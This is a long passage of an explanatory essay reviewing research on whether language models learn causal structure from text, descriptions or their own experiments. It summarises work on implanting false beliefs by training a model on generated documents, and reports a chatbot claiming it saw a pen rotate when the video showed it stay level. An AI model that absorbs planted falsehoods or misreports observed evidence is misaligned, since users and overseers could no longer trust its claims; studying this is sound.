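2. Setting V₁ to 3 replaces its equation and leaves the equation for V₂ alone.
3. The disturbance was the same, so V₂ would have been 3 − 0.3 = 2.7.

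Someone who knew the equations but ignored what happened on that occasion would have answered 3.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte left out all the inference strings for 1,000 randomly chosen systems, so the training data on those systems contained only noisy reports of what happened in them and no counterfactual questions. After training, they tested the network on 10,000 counterfactual questions. The table gives the average error in the mean, alongside the error from always giving the average answer.

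| Systems | Network's error | Error from always giving the average |
|---|---|---|
| Data and inference strings in training | 0.017 | 2.340 |
| Data strings only | 0.016 | 2.237 |

Both of the network's errors are much smaller than 0.1, the smallest step it can write. It did as well on the 1,000 systems as on the rest.

Reciting can't explain this, because the training text contained no answers about those systems. The network must have inferred from the data strings how each system was wired, then applied a method it had learned from the worked answers about other systems. Butkus and Kriegeskorte draw the same conclusion in the longer version of the paper, presented at the NeurIPS conference.

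They also looked for the wiring inside the network by training a simple decoder to read a system's ten numbers from the network's internal activity just after it had processed the system's name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The decoder did clearly better than that on many of the numbers from about the fifth of the network's twelve layers (stages of processing) onward. At its best, it read one number almost perfectly and the others correctly between 50% and 77% of the time.

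A decoder can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the network's internal activity until the decoder detected an effect of V₁ on V₂ in a system that had none. The network's answers then changed to those the equations give when the effect is present. Oddly, they made this change in the third layer, where the decoder had identified that effect correctly only 40% of the time, so it remains unclear how the network stores it. Still, the predicted change in its answers would be hard to explain if the network weren't using something like a causal model.

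### What the invented systems left out

Butkus and Kriegeskorte call their setting a toy, and it is simpler than it looks. In every system, variables can affect only those later in a fixed order, so V₁ can affect V₂ but V₂ can never affect V₁. No system has hidden common causes. The problem of the two boxes of lamps therefore never arose. Once the network had learned these regularities, ordinary statistics on records of a system left alone would have been enough to recover the wiring. The held-out systems also closely resembled the others, since changing any one of a system's ten numbers gives another system in the set.

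Real text is much messier than the invented language, in which every string was true and a symbol showed whether somebody had set a value or merely observed it. Books often fail to make this distinction clear, as do the church records of Murcia. Butkus lists as an open question whether the findings extend to real language models.

Even so, the result bears on the premise that causal assumptions can't come from the data. The network began with no information about how "set" differs from "observed", which were just two symbols among many. It learned the difference because the numbers that follow them behave differently, and it learned well enough to answer new questions. Tiehen describes a machine in a similar position, which can't learn "pain" because it has no grasp of "causes". But by learning to predict symbols, this network acquired something that works like a grasp of interventions.

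The argument fails even if, as a defender could say, the network's design contained a hidden causal assumption from the start. Commercial language models have the same general design, so the premise that they start with no causal assumptions would then be false.

This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that experiments alone don't generally settle counterfactual questions. The network could answer such questions only because it had learned from worked answers about other systems what kind of systems these were. Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", still holds because the text supplied the causal information.

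An earlier experiment found something similar in a language for steering a robot. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a network on short programs of six to ten commands, such as "move" and "turn right". Each program came with an eight-by-eight grid, written out as symbols, as it was before the robot started and after it finished. The text never showed the grid in between, but Jin and Rinard could read the intermediate grids from the network's internal activity, even for sequences of commands it hadn't seen before.

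A decoder might have worked out those grids without help from the network. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the commands different meanings and trained a decoder to read the grids those meanings would have produced. If the decoder were working out the grids by itself, it should have done as well with the false meanings as with the true ones. Decoding was more accurate with the true meanings, so the network had learned something about what each command does to the grid.

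### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

A model that learns causes from reports needs somebody to have reported them. It would rely less on other people if it could also learn from text how to investigate a new system. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a machine could become a scientist by reading only a textbook of past experiments (*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, 2023).

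Their first machine learned by imitating records of an expert program, without experimenting itself. For each system of five variables, A to E, the expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then chose the intervention that would raise a given target variable the most. In the records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the machine systems in which D was the strongest influence on E, and let it experiment. It found the new link and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more often than they matched simple shortcuts, such as repeating whichever action had given the highest value so far.

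In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The machine learned to test exactly those five, including in combinations it had never seen the expert test.

Explanations also helped. Suppose that in every training example the right object is the only red one and also the only round one. The examples don't show whether colour or shape matters, but the explanation "it is right because it is the only round one" does. Lampinen and colleagues found that machines that learned from such explanations could handle new cases even when the examples alone were completely ambiguous.

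The researchers then tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. It is still a useful test case because its makers trained it only to predict text. Given a few written examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy of intervening to new problems. It might have done worse without the examples, so this doesn't show that it could use the strategy unaided, but the examples were also text.

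At test time, the machine in the first experiment had to intervene on a new system to discover its causal structure, because watching was not enough. It could learn how to experiment from other people's records, but it still had to run experiments on the new system to find out what they would show.

### Current models on unfamiliar problems

More recent work has tested language models on systems they can't have read about. *Counterfactual Reasoning* used invented problems like the one about V₁ and V₂, in which the model has to infer the random disturbance on one occasion and apply it to a hypothetical one. Language models could do this from examples in their prompt. Among networks the researchers trained themselves, deeper ones and those trained on more varied data performed better.

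*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to choose interventions on simulated systems. The model received a diagram of which variables affect which, and the aim was to learn the exact form of each effect. In systems of five variables, its choices led to a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method of planning experiments that used the same number of interventions. The model learned to concentrate on variables that share an effect, because you can't tell how much each one contributes without varying them separately. It learned this from the results of simulated interventions, so its success is not evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. Cooper and Velasquez think text also helped, because much of what a language model reads is causal claims, which give it a rough idea of what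 an intervention is likely to do.

The hardest recent test, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), consists of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 when it could search the web and run its own programs, and 46 when it could only run programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but in each case the error was in the specialist's solution.

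The small effect of searching suggests that the models had memorised much of the physics literature, but the problems asked for results that weren't in it. One concerned a black string, a long, thin relative of a black hole, in four dimensions, while the nearest published calculation was for five. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, the same kind of mistake Ben made when he used the formula for a weight on a cord to time a solid bar. Astra adapted the calculation correctly. It had to know which parts of the formula depended on the number of dimensions, which is much closer to understanding the formula than to reciting it.

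Most of these problems require predicting what a system would do under conditions that nobody has written up, so they test the ability to apply an account to new cases. Their scores depend only on the final answer, not on the explanation. Chandra and colleagues point out that finding the right question and building a theory are separate skills, and that both still depend on human physicists.

Astra and Opus 5.5 learned through both text prediction and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. So these results can't show that prediction alone would have been enough. But being scored on a problem doesn't involve observing a black string. Whatever the models understand about such objects came from written accounts and from practice at reasoning about them. The specialists who set the problem had never measured a black string either.

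### What is left of the argument

Causal assumptions can come from the data. Text contains causal statements, reports of interventions and worked examples of causal reasoning, and a network can learn from all three. Pearl thinks people are born with a causal template that they update as they learn. That may be true of people, but Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network learned to reason about interventions without anyone building such a template into it.

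Tiehen's conclusion about minds rests on the same premise, because he assumes Pearl's view. If a model can learn causal relations from text, this argument doesn't rule out its learning that fear causes flight. He also argues that language models pass tests about other people's beliefs by a different mechanism than people do. That could still be right, but it would have to rest on evidence about how the models work rather than on a theorem.

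Pearl's original claim still holds for networks that learn from records of a system that no one intervened in. Researchers disagree about how much causal structure such networks can recover. In *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, Math and Lienhart (2026) prove that reducing the usual prediction error also lowers an upper bound on the error in identifying causes, and their method did well on diagnostic logs from vehicles. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that such a guarantee must rest on assumptions about the systems. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues examined a network that seemed in early experiments to recover which series of measurements help to predict which others, and concluded that it does not discover causal structure. Even if it had recovered these relations, that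 would not have identified causes, because the prayers in Murcia also helped to predict rain without causing it.

Text also exposes a model to other people's mistakes. If a network learned only from books by the priests of Murcia, the best way to predict the next sentence would often be to continue as though prayer brought rain. Adding Xunzi and the economists to its training text could help, but training rewards it for predicting every writer, right or wrong. To work out which of them to believe, it has to weigh their reasons and evidence, as any reader does.

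## How many measurements is a correct description worth?

To weigh an account against data, a reader needs to know how much data it is worth. Suppose Ana's timings of a single small swing scatter by about 0.1 seconds around the true period. The average of n timings scatters by 0.1/√n, so she needs 100 timings to get within about 0.01 seconds. If Ben's formula is right to within 0.01 seconds, it is worth 100 of her timings. For a 60-degree swing, the formula is wrong by about 0.15 seconds, which is more than the typical error of a single timing.

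Nguyen and colleagues turn this comparison into a general measure by adapting effective sample size, an idea from Bayesian statistics. They define a description's worth as the number of extra examples a learner without it would need to predict as well as a learner who has it.

### A note about five dials

One can picture their setting as a machine with dials and a gauge. Turning a dial by one unit moves the gauge by a fixed amount, which differs from dial to dial, and the effects add up:

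y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + noise

Here x₁ to x_d are the dial settings, w₁ to w_d are the unknown amounts, y is the reading, and the noise scatters readings by about 1 unit. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted reading and the noise-free reading.

Ana sets the dials at random and records the gauge. Ben has a note that estimates each of the d numbers. The note's *specificity*, c, measures how precise these estimates are. It equals 1/τ², where τ is the typical error of each estimate, so estimates that are off by 0.1 give c = 100. The note's *reliability*, p, is the probability that it describes this machine and not another. Suppose first that p = 1 and Ana starts out knowing almost nothing about the numbers.

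1. Each of Ben's estimates adds τ², or 1/c, to his squared error. With d dials, his error is d/c.
2. If every reading were equally informative about every dial, t readings would leave Ana with an error of d/t. But random settings sometimes barely move a dial, which leaves its number poorly known. Her average error is therefore larger, d/(t − d − 1), once t is more than d + 1.
3. The two errors are equal when t − d − 1 = c, so t = c + d + 1.

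With five dials and c = 100, Ben's error is 5/100 = 0.05. Ana's error is about 0.36 after 20 readings and 5/(106 − 6) = 0.05 after 106. If she chose settings that gave equal information about every dial, she would match Ben's error after 100 readings.

How many readings a note is worth depends on the instrument and on what Ana already knows. On a gauge with half the scatter, each reading is worth four of the old ones, so Ben's note is worth only 25 + 5 + 1 = 31 readings. If Ana knows that each number probably lies between −6 and 6, a note with c = 100 is still worth about 106 readings, but a vague note with c = 1 is worth 5.9, not the 7 that the formula gives.

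A note that covers only some of the dials is worth little at first. If it gives three of the five numbers just as precisely, it is worth about three readings, because nearly all of Ben's error comes from the other two dials. Once 100 readings have given Ben good estimates of those two, the same note is worth 44 more readings.

### What one chance in ten of a mistake costs

Now suppose that one note in ten describes the wrong machine, and that Ben can't tell which. Before he sees any readings, his best guess for each dial is nine tenths of the number in the note. Even if the note is perfectly exact whenever it applies, he will sometimes be badly wrong. The average square of the true numbers is 10, so:

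- When the note applies, his guess is a tenth too small, which costs 0.1² × 10 = 0.1 per dial.
- When it describes another machine, his guess has nothing to do with the true number, which costs 10 + 0.9² × 10 = 18.1 per dial.
- On average he loses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 18.1 = 1.9 per dial, or 9.5 for all five.

Someone with neither note nor readings has an error of 50. Each of Ana's first few readings removes nearly one dial's share of that error, about 10, so she gets down to 9.5 after 4.7 readings. The note that was worth 106 readings is therefore worth fewer than five. Making the note more precise by raising c from 1 to 100 multiplies its worth by about 18 if it certainly applies, but if that is in doubt, its worth rises only from 4.1 to 4.7 readings.

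Whatever the machine's distributions, a note with a one in ten chance of being irrelevant leaves Ben with at least a tenth of the error he would have had without it.

Readings can restore most of the lost value. The table gives each note's worth in further readings, before any data and after 100 readings.

| Ben's note | Before any readings | After 100 readings |
|---|---|---|
| All five numbers, precise, certain to apply | 106 | 103 |
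| Three of the five numbers, precise, certain to apply | 3.2 | 44 |
| All five numbers, precise, one chance in ten of the wrong machine | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| All five numbers, very vague, certain to apply | 4.7 | 0.45 |

The doubtful note and the vague note are worth the same at first, but only the doubtful one becomes worth more as Ben takes readings. Its value rises slowly at first. It is still worth only 4.6 readings after he has taken three, and 18.5 after eight. A reading that clashes with the note may show quickly that the note is wrong, but Ben then has to learn five numbers from scratch, which takes at least five readings. Once he has those, a wrong note does him little harm and a right one gives him its full precision.

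Measurements give Ben information about the five numbers, and a good note can replace many of those measurements. He also needs measurements to check whether the note applies to the machine in front of him. Adding detail to the note can't replace that check, just as more reading couldn't tell him whether the hall clock ran slow.

Ben could also settle whether a note applies by matching a serial number on it to one on the machine, and raising p even a little is worth a lot. For a note with c = 10, Nguyen and colleagues put the worth at 4.7 readings when p is 0.9, 9.0 when p is 0.99 and 15.9 when the note certainly applies. Their equations don't depend on who took the readings, so if Ana posts hers to Ben, he can check the note against them as well as she can. But her letter, like the note, might concern the wrong machine, whereas Ana only has to be standing at the right one. Contact with the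 machine therefore gives her a real advantage in evidence.

### Do language models give descriptions the right weight?

Nguyen and colleagues first trained small neural networks from scratch on millions of these problems. When descriptions at test time were as reliable as those in training, the networks came close to the ideal learner, gaining as much from a description as from 14.3 examples, compared with 16.1 for the ideal learner. But networks trained with one wrong description in ten gave every description less weight, and got only 60% of the ideal value when all the descriptions were correct. Networks trained only on correct descriptions relied on them too heavily. When one in ten was wrong at test time, their predictions from the sixth example onward were worse with a description than without one.

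The researchers then gave six pretrained language models a simpler problem, which was to guess the average of numbers with a standard deviation of 60. Suppose the description puts the average at 510, with a standard deviation of 10, and the model sees one example, 548. The description is as precise as (60/10)² = 36 examples, so the ideal guess is (36 × 510 + 548)/37, or about 511. A model that gave the description and the example equal weight would guess 529.

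| Description | Ideal learner | Models reasoning step by step | Models answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise, certain to apply | 34.6 examples | Close to ideal for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B | Less than a third of the ideal |
| Precise, one chance in ten of being wrong | 5.0 examples | Ideal for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, two thirds of it for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1 example for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol |

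Precise descriptions are also more accurate, so the models might have done well with them just by copying the number. To test this, the researchers gave them the same descriptions but stated a margin of 30 instead of 10. The ideal value fell to 13.7 examples, and the values for Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and Gemma fell to between 11 and 14, so these models were using the stated margin.

In the second row of the table, nearly all the value comes from noticing when the examples contradict the description. A learner that kept 90% trust in the description whatever the examples showed would gain only as much from it as from 0.3 examples. With reasoning, two of the models matched the ideal learner at deciding when to stop believing the description. Even with reasoning, the small model gpt-oss-20b made arithmetic errors in about 2% of its replies when given a description. The prompts also gave precision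 and reliability as numbers, which few books do. People might not do as well, since they choose differently after reading odds than after sampling them.

### Reading a description and acting on it

In those tests, the model's input included the description. A language model reads most of its text earlier, during training, and that text is harder to use when answering a question.

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training text contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. They then asked GPT-3 to reply as Pangolin to an ordinary question in English. With 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 did the right task at most 6% of the time, little better than the 2% before training. With 300 different paraphrases, it reached 17%. When the question mentioned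 only the company that made Pangolin, so that the model had to combine two facts, the best score was 9%.

Reciting the descriptions was much easier, and even the smallest models learned to do it. Like Pritchard's boy, they had the account but could rarely use it. However, Evans (2026) points out in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining facts, so the low scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

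Berglund and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3 could learn which source to trust. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots, and for 40 of them the training text also showed which description was right. The test was on the other 20. When one outlet had been right every time, GPT-3 gave that outlet's description in 98% of cases. This fell to 92% when the outlet had been right three times in four. So a model can estimate a source's reliability from cases it can check and apply that estimate to cases it can't. The experiment tested only whether GPT-3 recalled the right description, and early attempts to test whether it would also act on that description were inconclusive.

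Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, came closer to measuring how many examples a description is worth in training. They wrote short arithmetic programs and trained models on 100 of them, giving both the code and worked examples. They then trained the models on the code alone for another 100 programs. The largest of the three Qwen3 models, with 14 billion parameters, then gave the right output for these programs 37% of the time, up from zero. Training on a program's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples of it. The similarity to Ben's 106 readings is a coincidence, but the experiment shows the same kind of trade between description and measurement.

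Models that skipped the first stage, which taught how descriptions relate to behaviour, learned almost nothing usable from the code. Even models that completed it did worse than models with the program in the prompt. In a test with ciphers, models trained on examples that favoured certain settings did well mainly on those settings, while models trained on the code handled all settings about equally. Training on both the code and the skewed examples worked best.

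Models can absorb false descriptions in the same way. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that assumed something untrue, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when writing oven software and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. It usually kept defending the false claim when another model argued against it. A false description in the prompt also changed the model's answers, but the model often dropped the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that special training strengthens the effect of such prompts, but not enough for the false claims to survive repeated objections.

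The model's other knowledge protected it. After reading that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, it used the false law in physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. The false oven temperature contradicted much less of what the model had already learned. The reader of the inaccurate book about the Comanche was in the same position, because that book was as consistent as the true one.

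### Getting the description out of the data

Ana also has to turn her readings into a statement of what the machine does. Some models can do this from reported data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance between "City 50337", which was Paris, and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named Paris, but together they fixed its position, since two distances usually leave two possible places and a third rules one out. When asked which city it was, without being allowed to write out any reasoning, the model gave the right name 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities.

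In other tests, the model trained on pairs of inputs and outputs and could often write down the function that produced them and run it backwards, from output to input. It did well with rules such as "add 14" but struggled when a rule combined multiplication and addition. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes later work in which models trained to pick risky options described themselves as risky. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models can also combine stated facts with data, using facts from earlier training to make inferences about examples they meet later.

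In Treutlein and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 did much worse when the data were in the prompt than when it was finetuned on them, but the prompt tests allowed at most 200 examples and no written reasoning. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models the same information in both ways and found that, overall, they used it more flexibly when it was in the prompt (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*). A reader with a few pages of Ana's notebook is more like a model given the information in its prompt.

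The inferences that models draw from training are not always causal. Suppose everyone in the training text who lives in France also speaks French and happens to write programs in Java. A model that learns that a new person lives in France may conclude that they speak French, which is reasonable, and that they use Java, which isn't. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in five language models that a single mechanism produces both kinds of conclusion by linking things that occur together, whether or not they are causally related.

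### What the number leaves out

Understanding involves more than prediction. Counting a description's worth in examples measures only how well it predicts more cases of the same kind. For small swings, the energy argument doesn't make Ben's formula more accurate, so by this measure it is worth no timings. But it lets him explain the formula and see where it fails.

The measure also assumes that enough examples could replace the description. This is true for the machine with the dials, where nothing hidden affects both the settings and the gauge, but not for the two boxes of lamps. No number of observations can replace the sentence "a hidden coin controls both lamps", so its value in observations isn't finite. However, a few dozen trials with the red lamp forced on or off would be enough to tell the boxes apart.

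A model can even predict well without learning why its predictions hold. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it accurately predicted orbits, including those in solar systems it had not seen. To test whether it had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it a small amount of further information about forces and looked at how it extrapolated. The law that best fitted its predictions of force made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which examines why this happened, compares the difference between predicting orbits and learning the mechanics to that between Kepler, who described the shapes of the orbits, and Newton, who explained them.

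Newton's law adds little to an accurate description of Mars's orbit if you only want to predict where Mars will be next year. But the law also implies that if the Sun suddenly lost more than half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape, because it would be moving too fast for the Sun's weaker gravity to hold it. You couldn't work that out from a table of past positions alone, however long it was.

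## Do language models learn more by running their own tests?

Vafa and colleagues chose the orbits that their network learned from, and the network couldn't move a planet to see what happened. Many language models can now send a query to a program or ask for an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next, much as Ana did when she cut her cords to different lengths. Several groups have tested whether models learn more this way than from data that somebody else collected.

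### Working out a hidden rule

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, hid rules inside small programs and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out each rule from inputs and outputs. Some rules processed a list of numbers, for example by returning the third one. Others allowed only certain strings of letters, such as some As followed by the same number of Bs. The rest were equations from economics that determine which of two baskets of goods a buyer prefers.

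In these equations a basket is worth U = (Σ aᵢxᵢʳ)^(1/r), where xᵢ is the amount of each good, aᵢ is its weight, and r depends on how easily one good replaces another. The program shows only which of two baskets is worth more. Suppose r is 1, so the worth is a weighted sum, and two goods have weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Someone who knows r but not the weights can ask whether 10 units of the first good are worth more than 4 units of the second (3 against 2.8, so they are) and whether they are worth more than 5 (3 against 3.5, so they aren't). Because the weights add up to 1, the first weight must be between 0.29 and 0.33. Two comparisons of random baskets would rarely narrow it down so well.

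GPT-4o got its data in one of three ways:

- **Random observations.** It received between 2 and 100 examples that the researchers' program had picked at random.
- **Its own queries.** It received ten random examples and then made up to 50 queries of its own.
- **Another run's queries.** It received the examples that another run of GPT-4o had collected, without the analysis that the other run had written along the way.

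GPT-4o's scores stopped improving after about ten random observations. A Bayesian program, which calculates how probable each possible rule is given the data, kept improving, so the later observations contained information that GPT-4o didn't use. GPT-4o scored higher on all three kinds of rule when it made its own queries. Like the students in Markant and Gureckis's yoked experiment, it did worse when it received another run's queries and results.

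Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing explains little of the advantage of querying. A random list or basket is already an intervention, because something outside the box sets it and nothing else affects the output. The strings are different because the random examples included only allowed strings, so GPT-4o had to query a string to learn that it was forbidden. But the run that received another run's queries also saw which of those strings were forbidden.

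Two people examined 20 failures on each kind of rule and found two common mistakes. *Overcomplication* accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on lists. When the rule was to return the third number, GPT-4o answered that the program sorted the list and returned the third smallest. That contradicts the first example in its data, where 97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51 gave 5, because the third smallest number is 51. *Overlooking* accounted for 16 of the 20 failures on equations, where GPT-4o guessed plausible weights without checking them against the examples. It made the same mistake with strings that repeated one piece three times, which it described only as "repeated patterns".

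The run given another run's queries also lacked that run's analysis, which probably explains part of its lower score. Letting GPT-4o analyse its data once every five queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on lists and from 24.1 to 34.7 on strings. A language model's answer depends on its weights and the text in front of it, and Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o always choose the most probable next word. A second copy given the whole transcript, including the analysis, should therefore give the same answer, whereas Ana can't pass on everything she gained from her experiments so completely.

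This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and three other models of that period also usually did better with their own queries. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, reasons at length before answering and showed some ability to keep learning from random observations. Querying didn't help GPT-4o discover the winning rule of a board game, where it had to set up a board and choose a move for each query.

### Adults and models with the same box

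Psychologists have long studied causal learning with the blicket detector, a box that lights up when certain objects are on it. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave a web version of it to 306 adults and six language models. Some of the four objects could turn the box on. Under the OR rule, any one of these was enough, while under the AND rule, all of these had to be on the box together.

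The AND rule is harder to discover. Suppose objects 2 and 4 must both be present. Testing the four objects one at a time never turns the machine on. This rules out the OR rule but leaves 11 possibilities: six pairs, four groups of three, and all four objects. If objects 1, 2 and 4 together turn the machine on, four possibilities remain. If it still comes on after the learner removes object 1, the only possibility left is the pair 2 and 4.

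A third of the adults ran their own tests, and another third watched the tests of someone in the first group. The rest proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. The table shows how they did under the AND rule.

| Adults | Identified exactly the right objects | Chose the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched somebody else's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, saw results of somebody else's | 12% | 57% |

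Earlier studies found that adults are bad at discovering AND rules, but those studies only let them watch. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. The comparison between the first two groups supports this, since both saw the same evidence. The third group is harder to interpret, because they may have done badly only because the procedure confused them. Someone who has just proposed testing objects 1 and 3 can easily attribute the next result to that test, even though it came from another one.

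All the models ran their own tests. The next table shows how often the models and the adults who ran their own tests identified both the objects and the rule.

| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |
| Adults | 67% | 94% |

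GPT-5 therefore did better than the average adult. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it also needed slightly fewer tests, an average of 10.4 against 11.2 for adults. Samiei and colleagues write that the models lag behind the best human explorers, but they chose those people partly for getting everything right. Each model faced only six arrangements of the objects, four times each, so the percentages are rough. No model received another learner's tests, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would have learned as well from them.

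### Tests that can't prove a guess wrong

A learner who chooses its own tests can choose uninformative ones. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, which doesn't reveal that the guess is wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this disproves the guess because those numbers don't fit it. Only six people found the rule at their first attempt.

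In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models similar puzzles, with up to 45 tries at each. In all eleven set-ups, models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. Success rates ranged from 6% for a small Qwen3 model that answered immediately to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their guess tended to find the rule more often.

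Two methods that psychologists had devised for people also helped. One was to take a property of the last triple and try its opposite. The other was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and a rule covering everything it excludes. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, instructions to use these methods raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. After further training on examples of this behaviour, models also did better on a blicket test.

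But choosing tests that conflict with the guess is only part of the skill. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's success rate rose from 23% to 34% when it reasoned first, although it proposed far fewer conflicting tests. A test that fits the guess can also be useful. If Wason's rule had been "even numbers below 20, going up by two", trying 30, 32, 34 would have shown that the guess was too broad.

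Learners can also fail to adjust their tests to the results. In *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues built a benchmark called Oracle from 96 hidden systems, including ciphers, circuits and moving objects. On circuits and ciphers, they gave three models either each query's result immediately or all the results at the end. A learner who adapts should do better with immediate results, but the models scored about the same either way. One model, o4-mini, explored a circuit mostly by switching on one input at a time. This reveals little about an AND gate, which needs both inputs on, just as testing single objects never turned on the AND machine. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

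### Results that change nothing

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied more than 25,000 runs in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B worked on scientific tasks, such as identifying the ions in a solution. The written records of a sample of runs showed that the agent ignored evidence it had gathered in 68% of them, made claims it never tested in 53%, and never changed a belief in 71%.

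These percentages should be read with caution, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models studied, labelled the steps in the records. Also, an agent that was right from the start had no reason to change its mind. Agents ignored evidence most often on routine procedures (82%) and least often on tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), so some of the ignored readings may not have mattered. But even the best model solved fewer than 60% of the hardest problems of identifying ions and molecules, where such habits would do the most harm.

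The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of another run that had succeeded. On the harder problems, this didn't help until the agents had nearly all the steps. Like the students who received somebody else's antennas, the agents benefited little from tests whose purpose they may not have understood.

Even watching something happen may not change a model's answer. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* (2026) describes a YouTuber who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what happens if you hold a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. They said the free end would swing down. He then let go of one end in front of a live camera, and the pen stayed level in his other hand. ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected."

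The article rules out a problem with vision because the chatbots could name the pen's colour and brand. But recognising a pen is easier than noticing whether it moved, so they may have either misread the video or disregarded it. Either way, the video didn't correct them. Ben could have corrected them in a sentence by saying that fingers can grip a pen firmly enough to stop it turning.

A structured procedure can help models revise their conclusions. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the rule of a blicket detector partway through. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when the software laid out stages of testing and reflection, and when a second model flagged that an established rule had stopped working.

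### Reconstructing a player from its games

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from ICML 2026, tested more recent models. For each of 75 hidden programs across five computer games, models had to write a program that would make the same moves. They saw recordings of the hidden player and could write opponents to put it in revealing situations. The best model, GPT-5, closed 72% of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden one, and the weakest closed 34%.

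Writing their own opponents helped the models only modestly. Rahmani and colleagues compared four models with and without this option in all five games, and it helped in 16 of the 20 comparisons. But the average difference between GPT-5's moves and the hidden player's fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 0 means identical moves. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved more, from 0.26 to 0.20, and the two weaker models did not improve on average. Stronger models wrote opponents that tested a particular idea, while GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing.

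In another version, the models received only a language model's summary of the hidden player's behaviour, and no recordings. The table gives the average difference in two of the games, and lower is better.

| Model | Halite: recordings and own tests | Halite: summary only | BattleSnake: recordings and own tests | BattleSnake: summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
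| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

All four models did better with the summary in Halite and with the evidence in BattleSnake. Rahmani and colleagues think summaries usually lose detail about what the player did in particular positions. These summaries also described the player's behaviour and did not give a correct account of how it chose its moves.

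In a further experiment, five models wrote programs to beat a hidden player over several rounds. Each model did this with only the rules of the game, with a reconstruction of the player's program, and with the program itself. Every model won most often with the program itself and least often with only the rules. So a complete, correct description was more useful than the best reconstruction that testing had produced, at least for winning.

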